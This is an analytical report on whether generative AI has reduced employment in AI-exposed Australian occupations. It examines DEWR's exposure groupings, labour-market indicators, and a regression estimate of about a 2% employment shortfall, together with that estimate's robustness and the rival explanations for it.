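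Programmers would not change DEWR's group comparison, because JSA's scores already place them in the most-exposed fifth. The comparison could change if other occupations moved into that fifth and pushed some out. Candidates include occupations just below it, such as ICT managers and university lecturers, and professions in the middle group, such as solicitors. If the occupations moving in were mostly professions, the graduate share of the most-exposed fifth would rise, and the headline about graduates would look more accurate than it does with the current scores.

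New scores are needed to tell how far this has happened, and DEWR lists updated exposure measures among its priorities for future work. A useful first step would be to give a current model JSA's original questions and count how many of the 355 occupations change groups.

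## What has happened to jobs in the exposed occupations?

The most-exposed fifth of occupations employed 5.6% more people in February 2026 than in November 2022, but all of that growth came before early 2024. Employment in the other four groups grew faster over the whole period. Unemployment also rose more among people who had last worked in the most exposed occupations than among those from any other group. AI would be expected to produce this pattern if it were reducing demand for office workers, but part of the pattern is older than ChatGPT. The whole Australian labour market has weakened since February 2026, which makes any effect of AI harder to identify.

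### Growth until early 2024, then none

Employment in the least-exposed fifth grew by 9.5% over the same period. DEWR's economists found that the most-exposed fifth grew the slowest of the five groups, and that its employment was slightly lower in February 2026 than in February 2024. The 5.6% growth therefore came in about the first 15 months, and two years of stagnation followed. The economists averaged each figure over four quarters, so the date when growth stopped is uncertain by some months.

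The gap is fairly large in numbers of people. Australia has about 14.7 million workers, and 27.0% of them, or roughly 4 million, work in the most-exposed fifth. Growth of 5.6% added about 210,000 people to the group, and growth of 9.5% would have added about 145,000 more. The two groups contain very different occupations and there is no reason to expect them to grow at the same rate, so the 145,000 is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI.

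Employers can often cut hours before they cut staff, so DEWR also tracked hours worked. This table shows the gap between the most-exposed and least-exposed fifths on several indicators, in percentage points (most-exposed minus least-exposed). A negative number in the first three rows means the most-exposed fifth grew more slowly.

| Gap between the two groups | Average, 2010–2020 | November 2022 | Latest |
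|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in employment | −0.1 | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| Growth in hours worked | −0.1 | −3.5 | −2.6 |
| Growth in job advertisements | −0.2 | −2.2 | −4.2 |
| Unemployment rate | −1.7 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Share of all employment | 8.5 | 8.3 | 7.4 |

The latest figures are for February 2026, except for unemployment, which is for November 2025.

The gaps in employment and hours growth were wider in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, than in February 2026. AI cannot explain gaps that already existed then. Both gaps have also changed direction over the years. For example, hours grew faster in the most-exposed fifth for part of the period after November 2022, then slowed again. Little looks unusual on these two measures alone, since the latest employment gap is within its usual range from before COVID-19 and the hours gap is slightly outside it.

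### Programmers, telemarketers and call centres

The six most exposed occupations should show any displacement most clearly, but DEWR's economists found no common trend among them:

| Occupation | Employment in February 2026 compared with November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Human resource clerks | Higher, after some volatility |
| Tourism and travel advisers | Higher, after a fall during COVID-19 |
| Telemarketers | Slightly higher, despite a long decline |
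| Keyboard operators | About the same |
| Filing and registry clerks | About the same |
| Call or contact centre workers | Lower |

These figures are hard to interpret. The number of travel advisers, for example, collapsed when borders closed and has since recovered, and a recovery of that size could easily hide a modest effect of AI. The occupations are also small, so sampling error can change the estimates a lot from quarter to quarter. That is why DEWR relied more on the five large groups.

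Software is a better test because the occupation is large and its AI tools are advanced. Employment of software and applications programmers grew by 25% to 199,000. Among related occupations, the number of database administrators and security specialists rose modestly, the number of business and systems analysts fell slightly, and the number of web developers and multimedia specialists fell considerably, returning to its earlier level after a surge in 2021. Total employment across the four occupations kept growing at a solid pace.

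Programmers account for almost 20% of the job growth in the most-exposed fifth. Excluding them, jobs in the group grew by a little under 5%, based on the same rough figures as above.

The growth in the number of programmers is evidence against a simple rule that more exposure to AI means fewer jobs. It does not show that AI has had no effect on programmers, because demand for software might have grown even faster without AI, or firms might be hiring programmers to build AI products.

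### Job advertisements

Employers tend to cut hiring before they dismiss staff, so job advertisements could give an early warning. DEWR used JSA's Internet Vacancy Index, which tracks jobs advertised online, and sorted the advertisements into the same five groups.

Job advertisements fell by at least 37% in every group after November 2022. Since the fall was so broad, most of it probably had little to do with AI. Employers had been hiring unusually fast as the economy reopened after the pandemic, and late 2022 was close to the peak.

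By February 2026, advertisements for the most exposed occupations had fallen back to about their pre-pandemic level, while those for the least exposed remained further above theirs. The growth rate has been lower for the most exposed group since November 2022. The gap, now 4.2 percentage points, is within its usual range, but it can add up if it persists. If one group's advertisements were steady and another's fell by 4% a year, the second group would be more than 10% behind after three years.

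DEWR's statistical modelling, however, suggests that job advertisements for exposed occupations were already growing more slowly before ChatGPT was released, so the raw gap in advertisements is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it appears.

### Unemployment by previous job

An unemployed person has no current occupation, so DEWR's economists assigned each one to an occupation group by the last job they held. They then calculated each group's unemployment rate by dividing its number of unemployed people by its labour force, which is its current workers plus its unemployed people. For example, a group with 97,000 workers and 3,000 unemployed people has an unemployment rate of 3,000 ÷ 100,000, or 3%.

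A receptionist who loses her job counts towards the most-exposed fifth, even if she is now looking for work as a carer. Once she finds a caring job, she counts as employed in the least-exposed fifth. The measure misses people who have never had a job, such as graduates looking for their first one, and people who have been out of work for a long time. It also leaves out those who have stopped looking, because they do not count as unemployed in official statistics.

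Office workers have traditionally had lower unemployment. Between 2010 and 2020, the unemployment rate in the most exposed fifth averaged 1.7 percentage points lower than in the least exposed fifth. The gap had shrunk to 1.2 points by November 2022 and to 0.2 points by November 2025, the smallest in at least 20 years. It narrowed recently mainly because unemployment rose among people from the most exposed occupations, not because it fell among those from the least exposed.

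The narrowing started around the beginning of the pandemic, well before ChatGPT. About a third of the 1.5-point change from the earlier average had happened by November 2022. The rest came in the following three years, so the earlier trend would have had to speed up to explain the whole change.

Unemployment rates for individual occupations are too volatile to use, but DEWR's economists found a similar pattern in broader categories. Unemployment has risen back to its pre-pandemic level among professionals and among clerical and administrative workers, while in the other categories it has been stable or has risen less. The national average is therefore more reassuring than the figures for office workers.

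This is probably the most worrying of DEWR's descriptive indicators, but it doesn't show the cause. Higher interest rates or the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom could also have hurt office jobs more than care work.

### The labour market as a whole

Most national indicators looked healthy in February 2026:

| Indicator | Average before COVID-19 | November 2022 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
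| Unemployment rate | 5.5% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Employment-to-population ratio | 61.6% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Volume underutilisation rate | 7.6% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| Hiring rate | 5.1% | 5.5% | 4.2% |

The employment-to-population ratio is the share of people aged 15 and over who have a job. The volume underutilisation rate is the share of the hours people want to work that they are not working. It includes both unemployed people and part-time workers who want more hours. The averages cover the decade to February 2020, except for underutilisation, where the data starts in 2014.

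All four figures were worse than in November 2022, but unemployment that month was at its lowest since 1974. DEWR considers global supply shocks and rising interest rates more plausible causes than AI of the later increase in unemployment.

National figures also can't detect a modest effect, though they can rule out an upheaval. Suppose AI had eliminated 2% of the jobs in the most-exposed fifth, or about 80,000. Even if every one of those workers were still looking for a job, the national unemployment rate would be only about half a percentage point higher. Nobody could tell from the unemployment rate alone whether AI or interest rates had caused the increase.

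The hiring rate is the exception to the healthy picture. It measures the share of workers who started with their current employer in the past three months, and it was below its average from before the pandemic. Fewer new hires is what one would expect to see first if firms were using AI instead of recruiting. DEWR gives several other explanations:

- The rate was also low in early 2020, before the pandemic and before ChatGPT.
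- It has been declining over the longer term.
- It fell in some earlier periods too, such as after the global financial crisis.
- The recent fall coincided with rising interest rates, which usually reduce hiring.
- People are changing employers less often, but those without a job are still moving into work at a higher rate than before the pandemic.

The last explanation is the most useful because it indicates who is affected. If AI were shutting people out of work across the economy, a smaller share of unemployed people should be finding jobs. But that figure covers all occupations, so enough hiring in cafés and care homes could hide a problem in office jobs.

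### Are workers shifting between occupations faster than before?

Widespread displacement should change the mix of jobs in the economy faster than usual, as some occupations shrink and others grow. DEWR measured this change with a dissimilarity index, which the sociologists Duncan and Duncan developed in the 1950s. American researchers have also used the index to look for signs of disruption by AI.

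The index compares each occupation's share of employment with its share in the previous quarter. The calculation adds up all the changes, ignoring whether they are increases or decreases, and halves the total:

index = ½ × the sum of |share this quarter − share last quarter|

Here is an invented economy with three occupations:

| Occupation | Share last quarter | Share this quarter | Size of the change |
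|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 40% | 37% | 3 |
| Carers | 35% | 37% | 2 |
| Drivers | 25% | 26% | 1 |

The changes add up to 6, which is halved to 3 because each worker who switches occupations changes two shares, that of the occupation they leave and that of the one they join. An index of 3 means that 3% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore last quarter's mix. Here, three of every hundred workers would move back to clerical work, two from caring and one from driving.

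The index for Australia fell from 5.9 in November 2022 to 5.5 in February 2026, and it also fell for young workers. The latest value is above the average of 5.2 in the decade before the pandemic, but DEWR considers it normal because the index has been rising slowly over the long run. There is therefore no sign that AI has made the mix of jobs change faster.

Like the national indicators, the index does not depend on JSA's scores, so it would show a large disruption even if the scores were completely wrong. But it has little power to detect a slow change. The most-exposed fifth's share of employment fell by 1.7 percentage points in the 11 years to February 2026, an average of about 0.04 points a quarter. If that pace doubled, the change would be too small to notice in an index of 5.5.

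Much of the quarterly movement also comes from seasonal swings in the underlying figures and, for small occupations, from chance differences in who is surveyed, rather than from real change. Because the calculation treats every movement as positive, these errors do not cancel out. DEWR's four-quarter average smooths the series but does not remove this noise.

### Was the decline already under way?

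The main rival explanation is that AI-exposed jobs were already in decline. Many are routine cognitive jobs, such as typing, filing and reception work, which earlier waves of computerisation had been reducing for decades. Borland and Coelli, whose research DEWR cites, found that employment in Australia shifted from routine to non-routine jobs over the past four decades.

Routine cognitive work fell from about 23.5% of jobs in early 2015 to about 20% in early 2026. Its share kept falling at roughly the same rate after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The number of people in these jobs has grown since then, but more slowly than in the three other types of work DEWR tracks.

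The most-exposed fifth shows a similar pattern. Its share of all employment fell from 28.7% in February 2015 to 27.0% in February 2026, and DEWR found that it fell at a similar pace before and after ChatGPT. At the average pace over those 11 years, the share would fall by about half a percentage point between November 2022 and February 2026. That alone would put the group's employment growth almost two percentage points below total employment growth. A good part of the group's slow growth could therefore be a continuation of the earlier trend.

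Growth in care work also weakens the comparison with the least-exposed fifth. That group was also losing share before ChatGPT, but it has since regained some of the loss. Its largest occupation is aged and disabled carers, and health and care work has expanded since the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI. Rapid growth in care work widens the gap between 5.6% and 9.5% even if nothing changes for clerks. The middle group, which includes nurses and teachers, gained the most, rising from 19.2% to 21.4% of employment between 2015 and 2026.

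The pattern is similar across broad occupation groups. *Employment by occupation, September quarter 2025*, from the Queensland Government Statistician's Office, reports that national employment over the year fell by 0.6% among clerical and administrative workers, and rose by 3.7% among community and personal service workers and 4.0% among professionals. This is consistent with both an effect of AI and a continuation of the trend that preceded AI.

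The old trend does not fully explain why employment grew for 15 months and then stagnated for two years, because a steady loss of share should produce steadily slower growth. Unemployment among people from exposed occupations also rose faster after 2022. But changes in migration, trade or consumer demand could have affected office jobs at about the same time, and descriptive figures cannot separate these effects from those of AI. DEWR built its statistical model to test for a break from the earlier trend and found a small one, but the result does not hold under every method.

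### The labour market has weakened since February 2026

The labour market has weakened since the period DEWR described as resilient. Unemployment was already 4.4% in May 2026, according to the minister's media release. By October it had risen to 4.9%, and the employment-to-population ratio had fallen to 63.3%, according to the ABS's *Labour Force, Australia, October 2026* (2026). These are single-month figures, whereas DEWR's 4.2% and 64.0% are three-month averages. The ABS's trend estimates, which smooth out monthly swings, were almost as weak, at 4.8% and 63.6%.

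The October rate was the highest in five years, according to the ABS's *Unemployment rate rises to 4.9%* (2026). It was still below the 5.5% average of the decade before the pandemic. Employment fell by 43,500 in October after falling by 39,300 in September, according to Xinhua's *Australian unemployment rate rises to 5-year high* (2026). Earlier in November, the Reserve Bank of Australia, the country's central bank, had forecast that unemployment would reach 4.7% in December, so the labour market was weaker than it expected.

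Most commentary on the October figures blamed the economy, not AI. *Australia Employment Declines below Consensus* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, quoted The Guardian's view that five interest rate rises in 2026 may have pushed the economy "past a tipping point". The Reserve Bank had raised rates to contain inflation from higher oil prices. The rate rises are enough to explain a general slowdown, though AI may also have contributed to a lesser extent.

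Figures by industry offer a hint of where the losses are. The number of filled jobs fell by 67,900 in the September quarter, the largest fall since 2021, according to ABS's *Largest fall in filled jobs in five years* (2026). These were some of the changes:

| Industry | Change in filled jobs |
|---|---|
| Retail trade | −22,600 |
| Administrative and support services | −12,600 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | +4,500 |
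| Health care and social assistance | +11,000 |

The fall in administrative services jobs may not be an effect of AI, because the figures are for an industry rather than an occupation. Administrative and support services also includes cleaning and gardening firms, and most clerks work in other industries. Professional services, which employs many accountants and programmers, added jobs. Retail is sensitive to interest rates because households with larger mortgage payments spend less in shops.

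A downturn makes it harder for DEWR to identify AI's effect on employment. Firms under financial pressure may cut office staff first, or may adopt AI to save money. Employment in exposed occupations would then fall for a mixture of reasons, so evidence that they did worse than others in late 2026 will not be enough to show that AI was responsible.

### Why the next figures will be hard to compare

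By early December, DEWR did not appear to have published the update it had planned for late 2026. The update depends on the ABS, which stopped producing tables by occupation while it moved its survey to a new system between April and August.

The ABS now sorts jobs by the Occupation Standard Classification for Australia (OSCA), which replaces the ANZSCO categories that JSA scored. It has applied the new categories to past data only as far back as 2014, according to the ABS's *Update on the Labour Force Modernisation and future release plans* (2026). That is far enough back to re-run DEWR's main statistical model, which starts in 2015, but not to recalculate the 2010–2020 averages that DEWR uses to judge what is normal.

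The exposure scores are a bigger problem. Suppose the new classification splits an old clerical occupation into two, one mostly data entry and the other mostly customer service. JSA gave the old occupation a single score. If DEWR applies that score to both new occupations, it will probably be too low for data entry and too high for customer service. Rescoring the tasks would be more accurate, but the five exposure groups would then contain different jobs, and a change in the growth figures could come from the new grouping rather than the labour market.

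JSA has made the same switch. Its *Occupation and Industry Profiles* states that the last data on the old categories is for February 2026 and that JSA planned to publish fuller figures on the new ones in November. JSA's *Strong growth in care, education and professional roles* reports its last trend figures before the interruption, which showed employment growing fastest, at 4.3%, in occupations that usually require a degree.

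The ABS now asks people about their occupation every month instead of every quarter, so a sudden change should show up sooner. But it warns that detailed figures from the transition period may be more variable than usual, and that it may not be able to fill every gap in the suspended tables.

Data on unemployment by previous job will take the longest to return. The ABS has moved its questions about people's last job to a supplementary survey, which it gives to only an eighth of the sample each month. It will combine the answers into annual estimates. It plans to publish the first, covering August to December 2026, by May 2027, according to its *Modernising the Labour Force Survey* (2026). DEWR had been calculating the unemployment gap every quarter, and its latest figure is from November 2025, before the economy weakened.

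## How large is the estimated effect, and how firm is it?

In DEWR's main statistical model, employment in an occupation with clearly above-average automation exposure was about 2% lower by February 2026 than its earlier trend implied. The estimate is statistically significant in that model, but in only 8 of the 17 alternative versions. Even if the slowdown is real, it could have causes other than AI, such as higher interest rates or the growth of care work.

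### How the model works

The raw growth gap between the most-exposed and least-exposed fifths cannot show whether anything changed when ChatGPT arrived, because exposed occupations might have been growing more slowly for years. DEWR's economists therefore looked for a change in the relationship between exposure and growth:

1. They estimated how employment growth varied with exposure before ChatGPT's release.
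2. They estimated the same relationship for the period after the release.
3. They subtracted the first result from the second.

The estimate would be zero if exposed occupations had lagged by the same margin all along, so a negative estimate means that growth shifted away from them.

The data cover 355 occupations over 45 quarters, from February 2015 to February 2026, with 32 quarters before ChatGPT and 13 after. This gives 15,975 observations. The economists rescaled JSA's automation scores so that the average occupation scores 0 and an occupation one standard deviation above average scores 1.

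In simplified notation, the model is:

expected employment = exp(occupation effect + quarter effect + b × exposure × quarters before + a × exposure × quarters after + s × exposure × post)

- The occupation effect allows for some occupations being much larger than others.
- The quarter effect captures anything that changes employment in all occupations by the same percentage, such as a general slowdown.
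- "Quarters before" runs from −31 in February 2015 to 0 in November 2022 and then stays at 0. Its coefficient, b, is the earlier trend.
- "Quarters after" is 0 until November 2022 and reaches 13 in February 2026. Its coefficient, a, is the later trend.
- "Post" is 0 until November 2022 and 1 afterwards. Its coefficient, s, allows for a one-off jump when ChatGPT came out.

The exponential function, exp, turns the sum into percentage effects. If a is −0.001, for example, employment in an occupation with a score of 1 falls behind by about 0.1% each quarter.

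DEWR estimated the coefficients using Poisson regression, a method first developed for counts. The more familiar method, ordinary least squares, would require taking the logarithm of employment. Zero has no logarithm, and in some quarters the survey recorded nobody in some small occupations. Poisson regression can handle these zeros, and it also works better when the figures are much more erratic for some occupations than others, as they are here. The data do not have to follow a Poisson distribution, as long as the equation describes average employment correctly.

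### Where the 2% comes from

These are the main model's coefficients:

| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend (b) | 0.000037 | −0.0011 to 0.0012 | 0.951 |
| Later trend (a) | −0.001381 | −0.0027 to −0.00005 | 0.043 |
| One-off shift (s) | −0.001191 | −0.0176 to 0.0152 | 0.887 |
| Change in trend (a − b) | −0.001418 | −0.0026 to −0.0002 | 0.018 |

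The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true value were zero and the model's assumptions held. Economists usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

Before ChatGPT, employment growth had almost no relationship with exposure. Afterwards, more exposed occupations grew more slowly. The change in trend applies every quarter, so over 13 quarters it adds up to:

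−0.001418 × 13 ≈ −0.018, or about −1.8%

DEWR rounds this to 2%. Adding the one-off shift would bring the total to just under 2%, but the estimate of that shift is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Multiplying the ends of the confidence interval by 13 gives a range of about 0.3% to 3.4%, so the data are compatible with anything from a trivial effect to one nearly twice the headline figure.

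The 2% is a shortfall against the earlier trend, not a fall in the number of jobs. Suppose an occupation with a score of 1 had 100,000 workers in November 2022 and would have grown to 108,000 on that trend. A shortfall of 1.8% would leave it with about 106,000. It would have gained 6,000 jobs instead of 8,000, which could happen without anyone being dismissed.

The estimate is also relative, because the quarter effect absorbs any change that all occupations share. By construction, an occupation with average exposure has no shortfall, and one with below-average exposure has a surplus. The 2% therefore cannot be converted into a national number of jobs lost to AI.

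Workers who change occupations also make the estimate harder to interpret. If a receptionist becomes a carer, employment falls in a highly exposed occupation and rises in a less exposed one. Both changes widen the gap that the model measures, even though total employment stays the same.

### Did the gap grow over time?

The main model fits a single straight line to the whole period after ChatGPT's release, but employers may have taken a year or two to start using AI seriously. DEWR's economists therefore also estimated the relationship between exposure and employment separately for each quarter, with November 2022 as the baseline.

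Only one of the 31 earlier quarters differed significantly from the baseline, and that quarter was during the pandemic restrictions. Chance alone would typically produce one or two such results in 31 tests. The estimates for 6 of the 13 later quarters were significantly negative. The most recent estimate was −0.017, so employment in an occupation with a score of 1 was about 1.7% lower than it would have been if the relationship had stayed as it was in November 2022.

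The estimates vary a lot from quarter to quarter and show no clear starting point, but they were consistently negative for at least the last year. This pattern fits a gradual effect of AI as the tools improved and more firms adopted them, but it also fits any other pressure on office jobs that built up over 2024 and 2025.

The six significant quarters are not independent evidence. Employment in an occupation changes slowly, so a low figure in one quarter is usually followed by another, and all the estimates share the same baseline. An unusual baseline quarter probably doesn't explain the results, though, because it would have made the earlier quarters look different too.

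### What happens when the model changes?

DEWR tested the result by changing one or two features of the model at a time. These are the most informative versions:

| Change to the model | Estimated change in trend | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None (main model) | −0.001418 | 0.018 |
| Felten's exposure measure (AIOE) | Negative but smaller | 0.25 |
| Anthropic's exposure measure | Close to zero | 0.95 |
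| Pandemic period excluded | Negative but smaller | 0.14 |
| Effect starts one year later | More negative | 0.0046 |
| Pandemic excluded and effect starts one year later | About the same | 0.042 |
| Data start in 2010 | Slightly smaller | 0.019 |
| Hours worked instead of employment | About the same | 0.068 |
| Job advertisements instead of employment | Positive | 0.092 |
| Ordinary least squares | Close to zero | 0.996 |
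| Occupations weighted by size | About 50% larger | 0.019 |
| No one-off shift | About the same | 0.057 |
| Control for the business cycle | About the same | 0.017 |

The versions with hours worked and without the one-off shift give similar estimates with slightly less precision, so their p-values just above 0.05 do not contradict the main result. The versions in which the estimate shrinks to almost nothing or changes sign are a more serious problem.

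#### Other exposure measures

DEWR considers the choice of exposure measure the strongest reason for caution, because only JSA's scores produce a significant result.

The negative estimate from Felten's measure offers little support for the main result. In the quarter-by-quarter estimates using this measure, the more exposed occupations rose relative to the less exposed ones between February and May 2020, and some of the most recent estimates are small, positive and significant. The overall estimate is negative only because fitting a straight line to the earlier period treats the sudden jump in 2020 as a rising trend, which then appears to flatten.

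The near-zero result with Anthropic's measure is also hard to interpret, because the estimate can depend on whose conversations go into the measure. For *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) rebuilt the measure ten times with data from different periods and services, and put each version into the same model of American employment. Switching from consumer to business use of Claude reversed the sign of the estimate in every data release that covered both.

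This is probably because Claude's users are not typical workers. Computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 52% of business conversations but 3.4% of American employment. When Yin and Ogut adjusted the data to match the workforce, the estimated effect on employment shrank by 93% and was no longer significant. The Anthropic version is therefore weak evidence against DEWR's result, and a negative estimate would have been weak evidence for it.

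Both alternative versions also covered fewer occupations, because about a quarter had no American score. DEWR published no version that used JSA's scores with the same reduced lists, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the scores and how much from the missing occupations. However, the missing occupations had close to average exposure on JSA's scale.

#### The pandemic

When the economists excluded the period from the start of the pandemic to ChatGPT's release, exposed occupations still grew significantly more slowly after the release (p = 0.032), and there was still no significant trend before the pandemic (p = 0.35). But the difference between the two trends was smaller and no longer significant, so the pandemic years contribute to the size of the main estimate.

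DEWR argues that leaving these years out has a drawback, because some lasting changes began then, including the expansion of health and care work. This objection is reasonable, but it also implies that the growth of care work can affect the estimate.

Excluding the pandemic and starting the later period a year after ChatGPT's release brings the estimate back to about its original size. Among the changes to the time periods, the one-year delay alone gives the strongest result. The delay is plausible, but quarter-by-quarter estimates from the same data had already shown a weaker effect in the first year. Dropping that year was almost certain to strengthen the result, so the stronger result adds little independent support.

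#### Least squares and the size of occupations

Ordinary least squares estimates an effect of almost exactly zero. DEWR's economists added 1 to employment before taking the logarithm because zero has no logarithm. This workaround is common, but Chen and Roth (2022) proved in *Logs with zeros?* that results from such transformations depend on the units of measurement when the factor being studied changes how often zeros occur.

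Here is an invented example. One small occupation goes from 0 to 2,000 workers, perhaps only because the survey happened to miss it the first time. A larger one goes from 20,000 to 22,000. These are the changes in the logarithm of employment plus 1:

| Occupation | Counted in people | Counted in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2,000 workers | 7.60 | 1.10 |
| 20,000 to 22,000 workers | 0.095 | 0.091 |

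The choice of units hardly matters for the larger occupation, but it changes the result for the small one almost sevenfold. A few erratic small occupations can therefore strongly influence the estimate. Chen and Roth list Poisson regression among the sensible alternatives, which supports DEWR's choice. The least squares estimate also has a wide margin of error, so it is weak evidence that the true effect is zero.

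The Poisson and least-squares estimates probably also disagree because the two methods weight occupations differently. Suppose actual employment is 1% below the model's prediction in two occupations, one with 100,000 workers and the other with 1,000. Poisson regression treats these as errors of 1,000 people and 10 people, so the larger occupation has far more influence. Least squares on logarithms treats both as errors of about 1%. *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (Benatia, Bellégo and Pape, 2022) shows that such differences in weighting can lead to very different estimates from the same data.

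DEWR says its main model weights large and small occupations equally, but the model uses Poisson regression, which already gives large occupations more weight. The version weighted by size gives them even more, and its estimate is about 50% larger. Across the three versions, the estimated effect grows as large occupations get more weight.

This suggests that the result mainly reflects a few dozen large occupations, not exposed occupations in general. That isn't necessarily a flaw, because most people work in large occupations. But the result could mean that growth slowed in large office occupations such as general clerks, or that it sped up in large, less exposed ones such as aged and disabled carers. Running least squares on only the occupations that never have zero employment would be a useful check, because it would remove the problem with units. DEWR's published tests do not include this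 check.

#### Hours and job advertisements

The estimate for hours worked is similar to the one for employment. But the estimated change in trend for job advertisements is positive, which fits less well with the theory that AI is responsible.

Job advertisements for exposed occupations still lagged after ChatGPT's release, but by less than before. The estimated change is positive but not statistically significant, and the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 makes any trend in advertisements hard to measure. Still, advertisements should have shown an effect first, and they do not support the main result.

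### How much could be chance?

DEWR's economists used resampling to check whether a few unusual occupations were responsible for the result. They drew a new set of occupations at random from the original list, allowing repeats, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. Each occupation kept its full history. They then estimated the model again, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

The estimates centred on the original figure, and just over 95% of them were negative. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on a handful of occupations. However, the result falls slightly short of significance on the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, which would need about 97.5% of the estimates to be on the same side of zero.

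The main model's p-value of 0.018 looks more convincing, but it may be too low. The economists had to calculate it from observations that are not independent. An occupation with unusually high employment in one quarter tends to have high employment in the next, and an event such as a lockdown affects many occupations at once. The economists therefore "clustered" the observations by both occupation and quarter, which means they treated those from the same occupation or the same quarter as related when working out the margin of error.

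Clustering works well only with many groups. There are 355 occupations but only 45 quarters, just 13 of them after ChatGPT's release. With so few quarters, the calculation can understate the margin of error and make a chance result look significant, as DEWR acknowledges.

When the economists clustered by occupation only, the estimate was the same but its p-value rose to between 0.05 and 0.10, which agrees with the resampling. Clustering by quarter as well made the estimate more precise, which is suspicious because allowing for a second source of error usually makes an estimate less precise. The small number of quarters may be the reason. The estimate seems to be on the borderline of significance, and the p-value of 0.018 seems to overstate the strength of the evidence.

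More quarters of data would help with this problem, but they would not correct a modelling error that affects every sample, such as attributing to AI the effect of something else that has been holding back exposed occupations.

### Would exposed occupations have kept to their earlier path?

The estimate measures an effect of AI only if the earlier relationship between exposure and growth would have continued without AI. This assumption allows occupations to grow at different rates, but it requires that nothing else began to favour the less exposed ones after November 2022. DEWR calls it a strong assumption.

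The lack of an earlier trend makes the assumption more plausible. If exposed and unexposed occupations had grown at similar rates for almost eight years, a gap that opened after 2022 would need a new cause. But this evidence cannot show that the cause was AI, because other things also changed around that time.

The economists also could only compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, because every occupation has some exposure. In *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021) showed for a simpler model of this type that such comparisons need the extra assumption that the occupations would respond in the same way if they had the same exposure.

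Suppose that a little help from AI lets electricians quote for more work, so firms hire more of them, while the same amount of help means a clinic needs fewer receptionists. Comparing electricians with receptionists would then mix the effect of higher exposure with a difference between the two occupations. Callaway and colleagues found that checking for earlier trends cannot test the extra assumption that both occupations would respond alike to the same exposure, because nobody had been exposed to the new technology in that earlier period.

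If AI has affected only the few occupations at the very top of the scale, such as keyboard operators, DEWR's model would still spread the effect across all of it. The meaning of the scale is also uncertain. *Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major 2026), a Reserve Bank of Australia staff note, points out that occupations with high automation scores also tend to have high augmentation scores. A high score may therefore indicate both a threat to jobs and a boost to productivity, and the model estimates their combined effect.

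#### Interest rates

Interest rates are probably the most serious rival explanation. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) studied American unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to 2025. They found that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then levelled off.

They also tested whether interest rates could explain the change. In a model without interest rates, exposure had a large and highly significant effect after ChatGPT's release. When they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the effect was no longer significant and explained almost none of the remaining variation.

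This is a warning for DEWR, because its model uses the same date and has no term for interest rates. But the American result does not apply directly to DEWR's model, because Frank and colleagues measured unemployment claims instead of employment, and used 22 broad occupation groups and a different exposure measure. Interest rates and the use of AI also rose over roughly the same years, so a model that includes both may attribute some of AI's effect to interest rates.

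In a related test, DEWR's economists estimated how each occupation's growth had moved with the national unemployment rate before ChatGPT's release, and added this sensitivity to the model. The result hardly changed (p = 0.017), so a downturn like those seen before 2022 probably doesn't explain it.

The test is less reassuring about interest rates. Unemployment stayed low while rates rose, so a control based on unemployment would miss much of the effect of higher rates. In addition, the largest swing in unemployment since 2015 came from the pandemic, when lockdowns closed cafés and shops while most office staff worked from home. An occupation's sensitivity to that shock may be a poor guide to its sensitivity to higher borrowing costs.

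#### Remote work, migration and care

Many exposed jobs can be done from home. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job postings, found that remote jobs were much more exposed to AI than others, and that their share of postings fell from 6.1% to 5.1% after generative AI arrived. If employers became less willing to hire remote staff for reasons unrelated to AI, exposed occupations would fall behind even if no one used AI. Major raises the same concern about JSA's scores. DEWR lists remote work as a possible cause but did not test it.

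Migration could also affect the estimate. If many new arrivals take jobs in less exposed occupations such as care, cleaning or hospitality, employment in those occupations will grow faster, and more exposed ones will look weaker by comparison. Growth in care work can distort the model's estimate in the same way as it distorts the raw growth gap.

DEWR could check how much health and care occupations influence the result by rerunning the model without them. The random resampling is not a substitute for this check, because most of these occupations would still be present in almost every round.

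### Why did the model find no earlier trend?

Routine office work had been losing its share of employment for decades, and the most-exposed fifth had been losing share since at least 2015. Yet the model shows almost no relationship between exposure and growth before ChatGPT. DEWR reports both findings but doesn't reconcile them in detail.

The most likely explanation is that growth did not rise or fall steadily with exposure. Before ChatGPT, the most-exposed and least-exposed fifths were both losing share, while the middle was gaining. A straight line fitted to this pattern is roughly flat because growth was weak at both ends.

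If so, the line could tilt downwards later without anything changing for exposed occupations. In this invented example, the figures show how much faster or slower each group grew than the average, in percentage points a year:

| Period | Least exposed (score −1) | Middle (score 0) | Most exposed (score +1) | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| After | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

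The slope is the difference between the most and least exposed groups divided by 2, the distance between their exposure scores. It goes from zero to clearly negative entirely because of a change in the least exposed group. The most exposed group lags behind the average by exactly as much as before.

Something similar may have happened in Australia, where the most-exposed fifth kept losing share at a similar pace after ChatGPT's release as before, while the least-exposed fifth regained some of its earlier loss. AI seems unlikely to have caused faster growth among carers and electricians, except by pushing some office workers into those jobs.

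This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because outcomes also changed among exposed workers themselves. Employment in the most-exposed fifth stopped growing in early 2024, and unemployment rose among people who had worked in it. The estimate of the earlier trend is also imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from −0.0011 to 0.0012 per quarter, so exposed occupations could already have been falling behind at almost the rate the model estimates for the later period. The p-value for the change in trend accounts for this uncertainty, but the lack of a significant earlier trend does not prove there was none.

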